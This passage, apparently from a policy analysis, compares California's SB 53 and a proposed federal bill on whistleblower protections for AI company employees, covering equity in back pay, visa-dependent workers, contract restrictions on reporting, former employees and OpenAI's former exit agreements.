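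Fear of losing equity may discourage employees from reporting danger even if Congress passes the bill. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures suggesting that engineers at Anthropic receive about half of their pay in equity. It is unsettled whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee had not yet earned when the company fired her, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also propose temporary work permission for employees whose visas depend on the employer they reported.

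SB 53 forbids a developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The federal bill would make such a restriction unenforceable but would not forbid the company to ask for it, so an employee who had never heard of the law might obey the restriction. Gitau and colleagues recommend an outright ban modeled on the SEC's rule. Unlike the federal bill, SB 53 does not name former employees, so it is unclear whether California protects someone who reports after leaving.

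Neither measure would fully prevent a repeat of OpenAI's exit agreements. A developer could still offer departing staff money for a lifelong promise not to criticize the company in public, as long as the agreement left them free to report to the recipients each measure lists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, wanted to be able to warn the public.
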